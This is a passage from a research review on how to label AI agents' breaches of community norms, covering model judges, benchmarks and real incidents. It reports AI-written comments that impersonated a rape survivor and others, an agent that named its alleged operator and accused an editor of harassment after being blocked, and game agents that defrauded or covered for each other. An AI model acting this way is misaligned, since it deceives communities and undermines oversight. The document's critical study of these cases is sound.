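Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, used model judges to check AI-written advice against the norms of five subreddits for people recovering from opioid use:

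1. They collected norms from the subreddits' posted rules, from earlier research and from votes. For the votes, they compared the highest- and lowest-scored replies to 50 posts and wrote down what might explain the difference, much as an earlier method called ValueScope uses scores to propose candidate norms.
2. They had GPT-4 reply to 17,341 posts from people asking for help.
3. For each of 21 norms, they gave Llama 3 a definition, with examples where needed, and asked whether each reply conformed.
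4. They compared the judge's answers with human labels on 50 replies per norm. Two graduate students labeled the replies, and a third person with clinical expertise settled the final answers.

F1 scores ranged from 0.70 for citing sources to 0.95 for matching the kind of support a person needed. The judge's mistakes often seemed to come from relying on surface features. It treated a reply as medical instruction because the reply repeated a dose that the person asking had mentioned. It marked long replies as overwhelming even when someone had asked for detail, and it accepted "I completely understand your frustration" as a claim of personal experience. Both models are now old, and a newer judge might avoid many of these mistakes.

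The scores also don't show whether the judge mostly missed breaches or mostly flagged acceptable replies, which an evaluator needs to know. For the norm against prescriptive guidance, F1 is 0.74, precision is 0.77 and recall is 0.75. The F1 score for a single category can't be lower than both its precision and its recall, so these figures are presumably averages over "conforms" and "does not conform".

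Some model judges are told to ignore unwritten norms. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulates agents that compete as marketers, chatbots or fishers and can report each other for misconduct. Its "ground-truth" verifier, GPT-5 mini, compares an agent's recent actions with a numbered list of norms. The marketers' list, for example, comes from Meta's advertising policies. The verifier is instructed not to make assumptions about "the broader context or unstated norms".

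This makes sense because their purpose is to test ways of penalizing agents that break known norms. But an evaluator who reused the verifier would again be matching rules, and so would miss breaches of unwritten norms.

Ye and Steinhardt checked the verifier against a more expensive judge based on GPT-5.4, not against human labels. The two agreed on 81% to 89% of agents. Some of the disagreement may arise because the GPT-5.4 judge also read the agents' reasoning and counted a plan to deceive as a violation, whereas the verifier saw only their actions.

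### Group chats with a hidden norm

Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, tested whether models can pick up a norm that nobody tells them. Each episode is a simulated group chat:

1. A scenario combines an event, such as the release of exam results, with a hidden norm, such as responding to bad news with dark jokes. It also specifies how the group draws the tested model into the conversation and how it sanctions a breach. The 14 norms form opposing pairs, so a model can't do well everywhere just by being polite.
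2. Gemini 3 Flash plays three or four members who know the norm and enforce it. The tested model sees only the setting, short descriptions of the members and the chat so far.
3. After at most eight turns, Gemini 3 Flash reads the transcript with the norm in front of it. It labels the messages that follow the norm, break it, sanction a breach or repair one, for instance with an apology or a change of style.

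Six models each took part in 1,000 episodes. The repair rate, or how often a model backed down within three turns of a sanction, ranged from 57.6% for Mistral Medium 3.1 to 84.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Models backed down more often after a direct rebuke (80.4%) than after members mockingly imitated them (61.4%).

These rates cover only episodes with a sanction, 547 for Claude and 573 for Mistral. Almost every episode with a breach also had a sanction, so the two models must have broken the norm in a similar number of episodes. Claude did better mainly in how it behaved after a breach. Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro also tended to commit fewer later breaches when they had seen more examples of the norm before their first breach (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). The other four models showed no clear relationship.

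The judge's labels are uncertain despite the number of episodes. In episodes with a breach, the type of sanction it identified matched the assigned type only 71.6% of the time. After spot checks, Jacniacki and Bilski attribute most of the mismatches to the judge rather than the simulated members. If they are right, the judge got the type wrong in at least one in seven episodes with a breach. They also give conflicting accounts of whether they excluded episodes that failed to follow the script.

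The labels can be hard to verify, as one published episode shows. Coworkers are tracing a software fault, and the hidden norm is to answer simple factual questions in one word or one line. Claude answers a question about some tests in a single sentence, and the judge labels this a breach. A coworker then says she will run a different set of tests, which the judge labels a sanction because members were scripted to ignore the offender. A reader who hadn't seen the script would probably see an ordinary work conversation.

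*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) uses a simpler test. The model reads a finished transcript in which other members demonstrate a hidden norm two or three times, then writes one reply. The norms include answering yes/no questions with only "yes" or "no" and offering no reassurance about failures. Each of the 38 scenarios is run three times, and the model passes a scenario if at least two of its replies comply. The table compares results from an ordinary prompt with results from one that mentions there may be a "repeated local pattern or norm" in the chat.

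| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told a norm may exist |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Average | 33.2% | 46.1% |

Two models account for most of the improvement. The average for the other six rose only from 30% to 34%.

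The scores under the ordinary prompt are low partly because the researchers kept only scenarios in which another Gemini model broke the norm without having seen any demonstrations. The 33.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often models comply with local norms in general.

A model can also recognize a norm and choose not to follow it. It might recognize that a group answers bad news with sarcasm and still give a kind reply. Winiarek and colleagues report that models could score almost perfectly when prompted to find similar earlier messages and copy their pattern. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be in deciding that the reply should follow the earlier conversation.

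That is fairly encouraging for model judges, because an evaluator can tell a judge to compare an act with members' earlier conduct. But the LoSoNA transcripts always contain the demonstrations, within 20 to 34 messages. In a live community, the only similar case may be in a thread from last year, or a moderator may have removed it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) defines normative behavior as behavior that a conventional pattern of sanctioning suggests. A single thread may contain one sanction or none, so a judge needs many threads to find a norm.

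Neither benchmark tests a judge in this way, because the judges in both had the norm in their prompts.

### What the designers know and what they don't

In both benchmarks, the designers chose the norm, so they know what the group expects without surveying anyone. They can also run comparisons that would be almost impossible in live communities, such as putting the same model in two groups with opposite norms. In SCENE, models complied 99% of the time on average when a group expected informal address but only 64% when it expected formal address. The models seem to have breached the formal norm because they failed to adjust their default style. All 6,000 episodes cost about $966 to run and judge.

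But the judge still labels whether a particular message broke the chosen norm, and it can be wrong. Winiarek and colleagues checked 100 of the LoSoNA judge's verdicts by hand. The counts below follow from their figures.

| | Judge says "breach" | Judge says "complies" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human says "breach" | 59 | 3 | 62 |
| Human says "complies" | 12 | 26 | 38 |
| Total | 71 | 29 | 100 |

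The judge flagged 59 of the 62 real breaches, a sensitivity of 95%, and did not flag 26 of the 38 acceptable replies, a specificity of 68%. The overall agreement of 85% does not show this difference. Because the judge wrongly flagged almost a third of the acceptable replies, the benchmark may understate how often the models complied.

The simulated groups are also much more orderly than real ones. Every scripted member holds the norm, and almost every breach is sanctioned, whereas Reddit's moderators left most breaches up. Each scenario tests only one norm, and some of these norms, such as including an analogy in every explanation, would be unusual in any real group. Some members of live communities also disagree about what the norm is, and models performed close to chance on moderation cases that divided human moderators.

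### Why predicting the average is not enough

Language models can be very good at predicting what people in general find acceptable. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from 555 people in the United States, covering 555 combinations of a behavior and a situation, such as laughing at a job interview, on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were. Three later models did better than between 96.0% and 98.7% of participants.

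The comparison favors the models because they had to estimate the average rating, while the participants gave their own ratings. Someone who dislikes singing on buses may know that others mind it less, but their rating would still count as an error. Strimling and colleagues argue that people's ratings largely report a shared norm, which would make the comparison fair. But participants might still have done better if the researchers had asked them to predict the average.

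A model judge can estimate average opinion perfectly and still mislabel an act in a particular community. Most people would find a thank-you comment harmless, so a judge that relies on their view will be wrong about such comments in r/explainlikeimfive. Suppose a community judges 95 of 100 acts as the general public would but objects to five that most people would accept. A judge that uses only the public's view will be right 95% of the time but miss all five of those acts, which are the main reason for studying the community.

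A national average also leaves out the history of the case. The survey can cover arguing at a family dinner, but not whether this member has already apologized twice or whether the host started the argument.

Research on differences between countries suggests that models have trouble with norms that differ from the average. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with the 2025 survey of 90 societies. On average, the models' estimates differed between societies less than half as much as the survey results did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For a typical scenario, their estimates correlated with the survey results across societies at only 0.23 to 0.33.

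The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behavior such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. If that is right, models will probably also struggle with a community's minor habits, which members rarely discuss. However, none of these studies tested the models on both countries and online communities, so the pattern may not hold for online communities.

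Naming the society in the prompt therefore helps less than an evaluator might hope, but a judge that isn't told which community it is judging may apply roughly American norms. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States.

Models can also overpredict punishment. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) had six models predict how people would react in 450 scenarios in which someone breaks a norm. The models predicted negative sanctions too often when people would expect nobody to act, and they matched human judgments less well as the observers became more socially distant. Members of a large forum are mostly strangers, so a model judge may too often predict that they would rebuke an agent.

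The LoSoNA judge was also too strict, but not all judges are. In all three of Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, the verifier had more missed violations than false alarms, at least according to the GPT-5.4 judge. An evaluator therefore has to check whether each judge is too strict or too lenient.

### When the judge and the agent are related

A judge may make different errors about different agents, which distorts a comparison between them more than making the same errors about all of them. This is more likely when the judge and one of the agents belong to the same model family, because models from one developer often share training data and methods.

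A judge closely related to the agent may prefer a style that resembles its own and excuse a borderline message for that reason. It may also miss the same norms the agent missed. If an agent posts an unwanted summary because nothing in its training suggests that anyone would mind, the judge may see nothing wrong with it either. Telling the judge the norm makes this less likely, but the two models may still share a mistaken idea of what counts as a "short" answer or a "polite" one.

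Suppose two agents each break a norm in 10% of their acts, and the judge is related to one of them. The judge wrongly flags 5% of each agent's acceptable acts. It catches 60% of the related agent's breaches and 80% of the other agent's.

- For the unrelated agent, it flags 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5% of acts.
- For the related agent, it flags 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 10.5% of acts.

The related agent appears to behave better, although both broke the norm equally often.

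In SCENE, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the scenarios, played the members, labeled the transcripts and audited the episodes. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the models under test, and Jacniacki and Bilski warn that the judge may have favored this related model. If Gemini 3 Flash got a norm wrong when it wrote a scenario, it could also have made the same mistake in the audit.

The easiest precaution is to choose a judge from a different model family than the model being judged, as Mittal and colleagues did when they used Llama to judge GPT-4. An evaluator can also rescore the same replies with a second judge. Winiarek and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as their main judge and rescored with Claude Opus 4.8. The two judges mostly agreed, and the main pattern of results didn't change, which is some evidence against strong favoritism.

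Judges from different companies can still share errors. Strimling and colleagues found that the errors of all the models they tested were correlated. GPT-4.5, for example, rated reading in church at 2.73 out of 9, while people's average was 6.43. If several models rate the same behavior too low, a panel of three of them will produce a confident but wrong label. The evaluator therefore needs some human labels for each agent, to check whether the judge's error rates differ between agents.

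### Correcting the judge's count

Once an evaluator knows a judge's error rates, they can correct its count of breaches. The acts it flags are a mixture of real breaches and false alarms:

flag rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 12% of an agent's acts, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate of breaches is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9.3%. Out of 1,000 acts, about 93 are breaches. The judge correctly flags about 75 of them and wrongly flags about 45 of the 907 acceptable acts, 120 in total.

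Suppose the evaluator takes the same judge to a new community, where it again flags 12% of acts. Its sensitivity is still 0.80, but it mistakes some of the local humor for breaches, so its specificity falls to 0.90. The true rate is then 0.02 / 0.70, or 2.9%. An evaluator who kept using the old specificity would report more than three times as many breaches as there were.

Specificity matters so much because most acts are acceptable. A similar change in sensitivity affects the estimate much less. If sensitivity fell from 0.80 to 0.70 and specificity stayed at 0.95, the estimate would rise only from 9.3% to 10.8%.

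Ye and Steinhardt's figures suggest that such shifts happen in practice. The table shows the verifier's error rates, calculated from the published counts on the assumption that the GPT-5.4 judge is correct.

| Simulation | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Marketers | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Chatbots | 79.9% | 82.3% |
| Fishers | 75.8% | 94.5% |

The verifier used the same model and prompt template each time, but it raised false alarms nearly six times as often among the chatbots as among the marketers. It flagged 56% of the chatbot agents. Correcting that figure with the marketers' error rates gives an estimated true rate of 73%. The GPT-5.4 judge found violations by 62% of the chatbot agents, so in this case the uncorrected figure is closer.

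A judge's error rates can also differ between agents in the same test. Under the prompt that mentioned a possible norm, the LoSoNA judge flagged 16% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies and 19% of Claude Fable 5's. In the hand-checked sample, it had wrongly flagged 32% of acceptable replies. At that rate, it would have flagged about 32% of each model's replies even if neither had broken a norm, so the formula gives a negative number of breaches. The judge must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of these two models' acceptable replies. Favoritism might explain this for Gemini but is unlikely to explain it for Claude, so both models' replies were probably easier to recognize as compliant.

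A single overall score isn't enough for the correction either. In the health-community study, the judge had an average recall of 0.75 and found that 35% of replies gave prescriptive guidance. If that recall is a simple average of sensitivity and specificity, both could be 0.75, and the true rate would be 20%. But sensitivity could also be 0.65 and specificity 0.85, which would make the true rate 40%.

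The error rates are also estimates. Suppose the evaluator in the first example measured specificity on 100 acceptable acts, and the judge wrongly flagged five. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is about 2% to 11%, so the true breach rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%, even if sensitivity is exactly 0.80. With 50 false alarms among 1,000 acceptable acts, the range for the breach rate narrows to about 7% to 11%. The evaluator therefore needs to label many ordinary, acceptable acts, which is tedious but improves the estimate more than collecting a few more striking breaches.

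Those labels should come from the community and the agent under study. The evaluator can estimate the breach rate directly from a fresh random sample of flagged and unflagged acts, as Park and colleagues did for Reddit, without relying on error rates from elsewhere.

The correction also applies only to the total. In the first community, about 75 of the 120 flagged acts are breaches, and in the second only about 23 are. The formula can't show which ones, so an evaluator who wants to say that a particular act broke a norm still needs someone who knows the community to check it.

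## Do labels made for human members fit an AI agent?

Most of the removals, votes and ratings described so far were responses to what people did. An evaluator who applies them to an agent assumes that the community would judge the same act the same way whether a person or an agent did it. This can be wrong for three reasons. Members may accept a comment from a person but object to the same words from a machine that hides what it is. An agent can also do harm through volume, or through a series of acts that would each be harmless alone. And some things agents do, such as naming the person who operates them, have no human equivalent, so labels made for human members don't cover them.

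### The r/changemyview experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, according to Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, a team from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview. The researchers wanted to know whether language models could change people's minds. The design had four steps:

1. A language model guessed the gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation of someone who had posted a view, using their posting history.
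2. Another model wrote a reply arguing against the view, in some cases tailored to those guesses.
3. A researcher checked that the reply wasn't harmful, and one of the team's accounts posted it without mentioning AI.
4. The team measured persuasiveness by the deltas, or awards for changing a view, that the replies earned.

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. In some comments, the account claimed to be a rape survivor, a worker at a domestic violence shelter or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

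Members reacted to these comments, and some awarded deltas, before anyone told them that a machine was the author. Vice's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit* describes a draft paper that reported the comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The researchers later decided not to publish the paper, so that figure may not be reliable. Even so, an evaluator who used members' reactions as labels in February 2025 would have recorded many of the comments as acceptable, or even exemplary.

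In late April, the moderators told members about the experiment and said that every comment from the accounts broke Rule 5 (CMV Mod Team, *META*, 2025). Koshy and colleagues' earlier survey listed Rule 5 as the rule about contributing something meaningful, and the moderators now apply it to undisclosed AI. One moderator also told Retraction Watch that the accounts had broken Reddit's site-wide ban on misleading impersonation (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). A comment's label could therefore depend on facts that its text didn't reveal.

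| Comment | Written by a person | Written by an undisclosed agent |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary argument against the view in the post | No breach | Breach of Rule 5 |
| The same argument, beginning "as a Black man" | No breach if true, deceptive if false | Breach of Rule 5 and probably of the impersonation rule |
| An accusation that members of a religious group caused hundreds of deaths | Depends on the wording and the thread | Breach of Rule 5, whatever the wording |

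The members who awarded deltas weren't wrong about the arguments, but they didn't know that an AI agent had written them. Their reactions are fair evidence of how the community would treat a person who wrote the same thing, but they are poor evidence of how it would treat the agent.

Some missing reactions are uninformative too. Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, a forum post based on 404 Media's reporting, reports that Reddit's spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts. A shadowban hides an account's comments from other people without telling the account holder, so members may never have seen those comments. The comments from the other 13 accounts were still up when the moderators made their announcement, but only because the moderators wanted members to read them in context. An evaluator who checked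 that week would have found comments that had stayed up for months even though the moderators considered them breaches.

### Objections and defences

Besides citing Rule 5, the moderators described the subreddit as "a decidedly human space" whose members had not agreed to take part in an experiment or to have a model profile them. They also objected that the researchers had switched from arguments based on general values to personalized ones without first consulting the university's ethics commission. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab said the whole community could be harmed because people may stop trusting that they are talking to other people.

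The researchers admitted breaking the rule against AI-generated comments and apologized. They defended the study by saying that people on r/changemyview ask for opposing arguments, that the team had reviewed every comment, and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. In a reply quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they also argued that malicious actors could already use the same models to manipulate elections, so the benefits of studying them outweighed the risks. The university's ethics commission called the risks minimal and said it had no power to block publication, but the lead researcher received a formal warning. A university spokesperson said the committee had advised the team to comply fully with the platform's rules, though this advice was not legally binding.

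The dispute matters for labels because most of the objections concern deception, consent and trust rather than anything in a particular comment. Raters who read the 1,700 comments one by one, without knowing where they came from, would have had no reason to raise those objections.

### TomWikiAssist

An AI agent created several Wikipedia articles under the account TomWikiAssist. Volunteers who check new articles flagged the writing as AI-generated on 6 March 2026. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the agent soon confirmed that it ran on Claude and OpenClaw, and added a notice to its user page. An administrator then blocked the account.

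The block was for running a bot without the approval that Wikipedia requires. TomWikiAssist (2026), in *The Interrogation*, called that fair. Wikipedia's ban on using language models to write or rewrite articles did not yet apply, because editors adopted it on 20 March, after the block, as Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) reports. The guideline in force at the time prohibited only generating new articles from scratch.

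A separate dispute followed on the agent's talk page, where blocked accounts can usually still post. The administrator asked the agent what it was for, and it answered at length and named its alleged operator. An editor posted a string of characters meant to trigger Claude's safety features and shut the agent down. This had apparently worked the first time but now had no effect. The agent responded with a section on "conduct concerns", in which it accused the editor of incivility and harassment and asked others to file a formal complaint. It then lost access to the talk page as well.

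An evaluator should label these acts separately.

| Act | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Generating new articles from scratch | A guideline already prohibited it | Breach of a posted rule |
| Running a bot without approval | An administrator blocked the account for it | Breach of a posted rule |
| Naming the alleged operator | Wikipedia restricts revealing people's identities, but editors disagreed about how this applies to an agent | Contested |
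| Complaining about an editor | The account lost its talk page soon afterwards | Unknown |

Human labels would be least useful for the last two acts. People who think another editor has insulted them are allowed to complain, so a judge trained on human cases would probably find nothing wrong with the agent's complaint. The loss of talk-page access suggests that somebody objected to the agent's behavior, but the agent had also just named its operator, so it's unclear which act prompted the sanction. A person who reveals someone else's identity is clearly responsible for doing so, but when an agent names its operator, the operator may have allowed it, or the agent may have invented the name.

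Labels made for human members can also be a poor fit for how people treat agents. Pressing a human editor for their real name could be harassment, but pressing an agent for its operator's name may be the only way to find someone accountable. Norms that protect human members don't automatically protect an agent, and an evaluator who counts the rebukes an agent receives should remember that some of them would be unacceptable if directed at a person.

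Authorship is uncertain here too, because the operator told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience. The blog post is therefore weak evidence of what the agent would do by itself. ForkLog also quotes someone who seems to be the blocking administrator as saying it was lucky that this agent operated openly, since others have an interest in staying hidden. A collection of known incidents will therefore overrepresent agents that disclose what they are, because they are easier to find.

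### A newcomer who wasn't one

A third case falls between these two, if the report of it is accurate. RuneBench is a benchmark in which AI agents play an old version of the online game RuneScape. Playground.ru, a Russian games site, reports that one agent, called Ender, started a thread written as a paladin's diary on the forum of Lost City, the fan project that supplies the game's software. Ender asked for help with a quest because it was short of iron bars. Players took it for a beginner with an odd style of role-play and kindly told it where to find ore.

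That account is second-hand. The developer's own description, Bittker's *RuneBench*, covers the benchmark's design and scoring but not the forum thread, and he may have written it before the thread existed.

The players' replies would be good evidence that a beginner may ask such a question in character, but they wouldn't show whether members mind spending their time on a program's shopping list. Some might be annoyed, as Matplotlib's maintainers were when an agent took a task meant for beginners, and others might enjoy it. Until someone tells the players that the request came from an agent and asks whether they mind, the label for it is "unknown".

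### Harm through volume

Suppose an agent on a beginners' forum answers 200 questions a day, correctly and politely. Raters who see the answers one at a time will label all 200 "no breach". But regulars who enjoy helping people now find every question already answered, and may well object to the agent's activity as a whole.

Wikipedia's editors worry about volume too. In *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026), Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the March guideline, says that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause more disruption than a person could. It is unclear whether TomWikiAssist edited faster or more than people do. The agent wrote that it had been editing "at scale", while The Wikipedian reports that it matched the pace and volume of human editors. The account's edit history would settle this, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on either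 description.

The 34 accounts in the Zurich experiment posted 1,700 comments over four months, or about 50 each, so no single account would have stood out. The pattern of one team posing as many different people appears only when someone groups the accounts by who ran them.

The evaluator therefore needs two sets of labels, one for single acts and one for longer stretches of activity, such as everything an operator's accounts did in a week. For the second set, raters can read a random sample of the posts along with the total number, the times and the list of accounts. Varying the total also helps the evaluator learn roughly where the limit lies, which labels on single answers can't show. For example, 10% of members might object to 5 answers a day, while 30% object to 50 a day and 75% object to 200.

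### When the other members are agents

On Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, the members who might object to a post are also agents. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, tested whether Moltbook's members enforce norms by challenging and correcting each other. They collected 10.7 million comments from the site's first weeks, in January and February 2026, and compared five of its communities with five subreddits on similar topics. The Reddit comments date from 2018 to 2021, before language models were common there.

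They searched for phrases such as "source?" and "that's wrong" to find challenges, meaning replies that dispute a comment or ask for evidence, and then checked what happened afterward.

| | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that reply to another comment | 66.3% | 6.4% |
| Challenges that get any reply | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| Challenges after which the challenged author returns | 40.9% | 1.2% |
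| Challenges followed by a real correction or clarification, according to GPT-5.4 | 47.4% | 2.4% |
| The same, according to Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 1.5% |

The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The two model judges differ by a factor of two on Reddit. When GPT-5.4 rechecked samples of the supposed challenges, it confirmed 66% of those on Reddit but only 22% of those on Moltbook. If none of the false ones drew a reply, the gap would still be large, with true reply rates of about 89% on Reddit and 8% on Moltbook.

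Much of it seems to come from how the site works. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave four models the same kinds of challenge while varying whether the model could see the text, received a notification or had more than one turn. GPT-5.4's replies contained signs of a correction 40.9% of the time when it saw the challenge and 7.8% when it didn't. The rate was 7.3% when it saw a comment of the same length that didn't disagree with anything, so the disagreement itself made the difference.

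Few agents on Moltbook reply to each other's comments, so an agent that ignores a rebuke may never have read it, and a lack of rebukes is weak evidence that other agents accept a post. The RuneScape project reportedly produced a similar case in a closed market of 24 agents. One agent took armor from smiths without paying and blamed a frozen script, and another declined to report a cheat because of earlier honest deals. An evaluator who counted complaints would have missed that fraud.

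Even where agents react, it isn't obvious that their reactions should count. Suppose a forum has 40 human members and 60 agents, all running on the same model. Thirty people and six agents object to an act. The label is "no breach" if everyone counts equally, since 36% object, but "breach" if only people count, since 75% of them object. The agents' reactions are also closer to one opinion than to 60 because they share a model, and an operator could add another 60 agents tomorrow.

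Whether to count other agents' reactions depends on what the label is meant to measure. If it measures whether a sanction followed, an agent's downvote counts as a sanction, and it may affect what people see. If it measures what members disapprove of or expect, people's answers should decide the label, and the evaluator should report agents' reactions separately. An agent's objection may reflect its operator's instructions, so it can't be taken as a belief about what others expect without further evidence. The evaluator could start by checking whether the objection persists when the prompt or the model changes.

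For a forum with no human members, it may be better to report only the pattern of sanctions than to claim that a social norm exists. Sympathy from agents outside a community also shouldn't count as evidence of that community's norms. When TomWikiAssist posted on Moltbook about the Wikipedia block, another agent offered supportive advice, but that advice is not evidence of what Wikipedia's editors expect.

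### Rating the same act with and without disclosure

To find out how much the author's identity matters, an evaluator can show members the same comment and thread but vary what they learn about who wrote it. Each member should see only one version, because someone who saw two would notice what had changed. The disclosure should appear in the account's profile, so that the comment's wording stays the same. Here is a made-up result:

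| What raters learn about the author | Share who see a breach |
|---|---|
| A person who joined last week | 10% |
| An AI agent, identified in its profile | 35% |
| An AI agent that hides what it is | 70% |

Being an agent adds 25 percentage points, and hiding that fact adds another 35. With 100 raters for each version, the margins of error on those differences are about 11 and 13 points. An evaluator who reused the label for a person would record "no breach" for all three versions, which would be badly wrong for the hidden agent.

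A fourth version can leave out the author's identity. Most raters will probably assume that a person wrote the comment, as r/changemyview's members did, so their answers help predict how members would react before learning that an agent wrote it. Raters' answers about an imagined agent may still differ from how they would treat a real one, particularly after a week of arguing with it.

### Comparing agents with newcomers

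Human newcomers make mistakes too, so an agent's record is hard to judge without comparing it to theirs. Matias found in an experiment on r/science that moderators removed almost half of newcomers' comments when no message about the rules appeared. An agent that had 30% of its comments removed there would be doing better than the average newcomer.

The evaluator should compare agent and newcomer comments from the same weeks and the same kinds of thread, and report both the rate and the total number of removals. An agent with 10% of its 300 comments removed has a lower removal rate than a newcomer with one of five removed, but moderators had to remove 30 of the agent's comments. The newcomers must also be people, which is harder to guarantee on a site where agents pass for beginners.

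Past removals of human members' comments can show how long moderators take to act. If 60% of the removals in a community happen within a day, the evaluator can expect an agent with 12 removals after one day to have about 20 in the end (12 / 0.6). This assumes that moderators act as quickly on agents' comments as on people's. The assumption fails when the breach is that the agent hid that it was an AI, because moderators can't act on that until they discover it. On r/changemyview, they found out only when the researchers told them, after about four months. For hidden agents, the evaluator should record one label for the period before discovery and another for the period after.

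### Consent and disclosure

An evaluator who wants real reactions to a real agent has to decide whether to tell the community. The Zurich team argued that disclosure would have spoiled its study. This argument has some force for research on persuasion, since people may discount an argument if they know a machine wrote it, but much less for research on norms. In a community that bans undisclosed AI, every comment from a hidden agent breaks the rules whatever it says, so the evaluator can't find out which comments would otherwise have been acceptable. To learn how members treat the same words from a person, the evaluator can look at what people have already posted.

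Members behave differently when they know an account is an AI agent. They may tease it, test it, ignore it or judge it more harshly. Labels from a study that discloses the agent therefore apply to agents that identify themselves, and shouldn't be reused for agents that don't. Evaluators need those labels to judge whether an openly deployed agent behaves well.

A compromise is to announce that some accounts will be agents for the next month without naming them, and to identify them at the end. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report made a related suggestion, drawn from the ethicist Sissela Bok, that people can consent to a type of secret without knowing its details. But the announcement may lead members to suspect each other. On r/changemyview, voicing those suspicions would also conflict with Rule 3, which bans accusations of bad faith. When the moderators announced the Zurich experiment,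 they had to explain that members could discuss the fake accounts without breaking that rule.

Asking a community for permission before deploying an agent can produce a label even if the community refuses. The r/changemyview moderators wrote that they would have declined the experiment, which is direct evidence that they regard undisclosed agents as unacceptable. The researchers could have obtained that evidence with one message. The moderators aren't hostile to research, and say they have helped more than a dozen teams. But moderators can't consent for every member, and communities that agree to host agents are probably more tolerant of them than communities that refuse. An evaluator should report how many communities refused, and shouldn't assume that labels from the communities that agreed also hold for the others.

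Live tests of hidden agents would still reveal some things that these designs can't, such as how long members take to notice. The r/changemyview moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion without deception by using a downloaded copy of the subreddit. Members can't award deltas in an offline copy, but for most questions about norms that loss seems small compared with the harm of deceiving a community that has asked not to be deceived.

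Isolated servers avoid that harm. FeedBagel's *rs-sdk* describes the software behind the RuneScape agents as providing "a safe, bot-only setting", in which an agent can cheat or spam without harming human players. But no community members are there to object, so the server's logs record what agents did without any community judgment of it. The evaluator can show those logs to people who play the game and ask whether they would tolerate such conduct from an agent on their own server. Their answers will be predictions, since they didn't experience the conduct themselves.

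## How can several imperfect sources be combined into one set of labels?

Each of the five sources of labels makes different mistakes, so an evaluator can use one to check another.

| Source | What it records | Typical error | Cost | Conduct without precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted rules | Expectations the community has written down | Misses unwritten norms and counts breaches of rules nobody enforces | Almost nothing | Poor. Communities tend to write the rule after the first incident |
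| Moderation records | What moderators and filters removed or approved | Misses most breaches and includes filters' mistakes | Low for the evaluator's own agent, higher for past removals | Only after moderators have seen it |
| Members' reactions | Votes, reports, rebukes and silence | Mixes disapproval with disagreement and boredom | Cheap to collect, slow to interpret | Fairly good, if members know what the agent did |
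| Rater panels | What people say they or others think of an act | Outsiders don't know the norm, and insiders assume others share their views | Highest | Fairly good, though people may not have settled views yet |
| Model judges | What a model infers from the text and its instructions | Falls back on average opinion | Lowest per act, plus human labels to check it | Poor, unless someone describes the new norm |

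Having several outsiders judge each comment is fairly cheap. Park and colleagues paid crowd workers $1.50 for every 30 comments and had three workers judge each one, so each comment cost 15 cents. Insiders who have to read whole threads would cost much more.

Taking a majority vote among the sources works badly for unwritten norms. Posted rules will nearly always count as a vote for "no breach", because the norm isn't in them, and moderators' decisions usually will too, because moderators leave most breaches up. All three remaining sources might then have to indicate a breach for the act to be labelled as one. Before combining the sources, the evaluator has to work out how each one relates to the fact that the label is meant to record.

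### Do the labels measure what they claim to?

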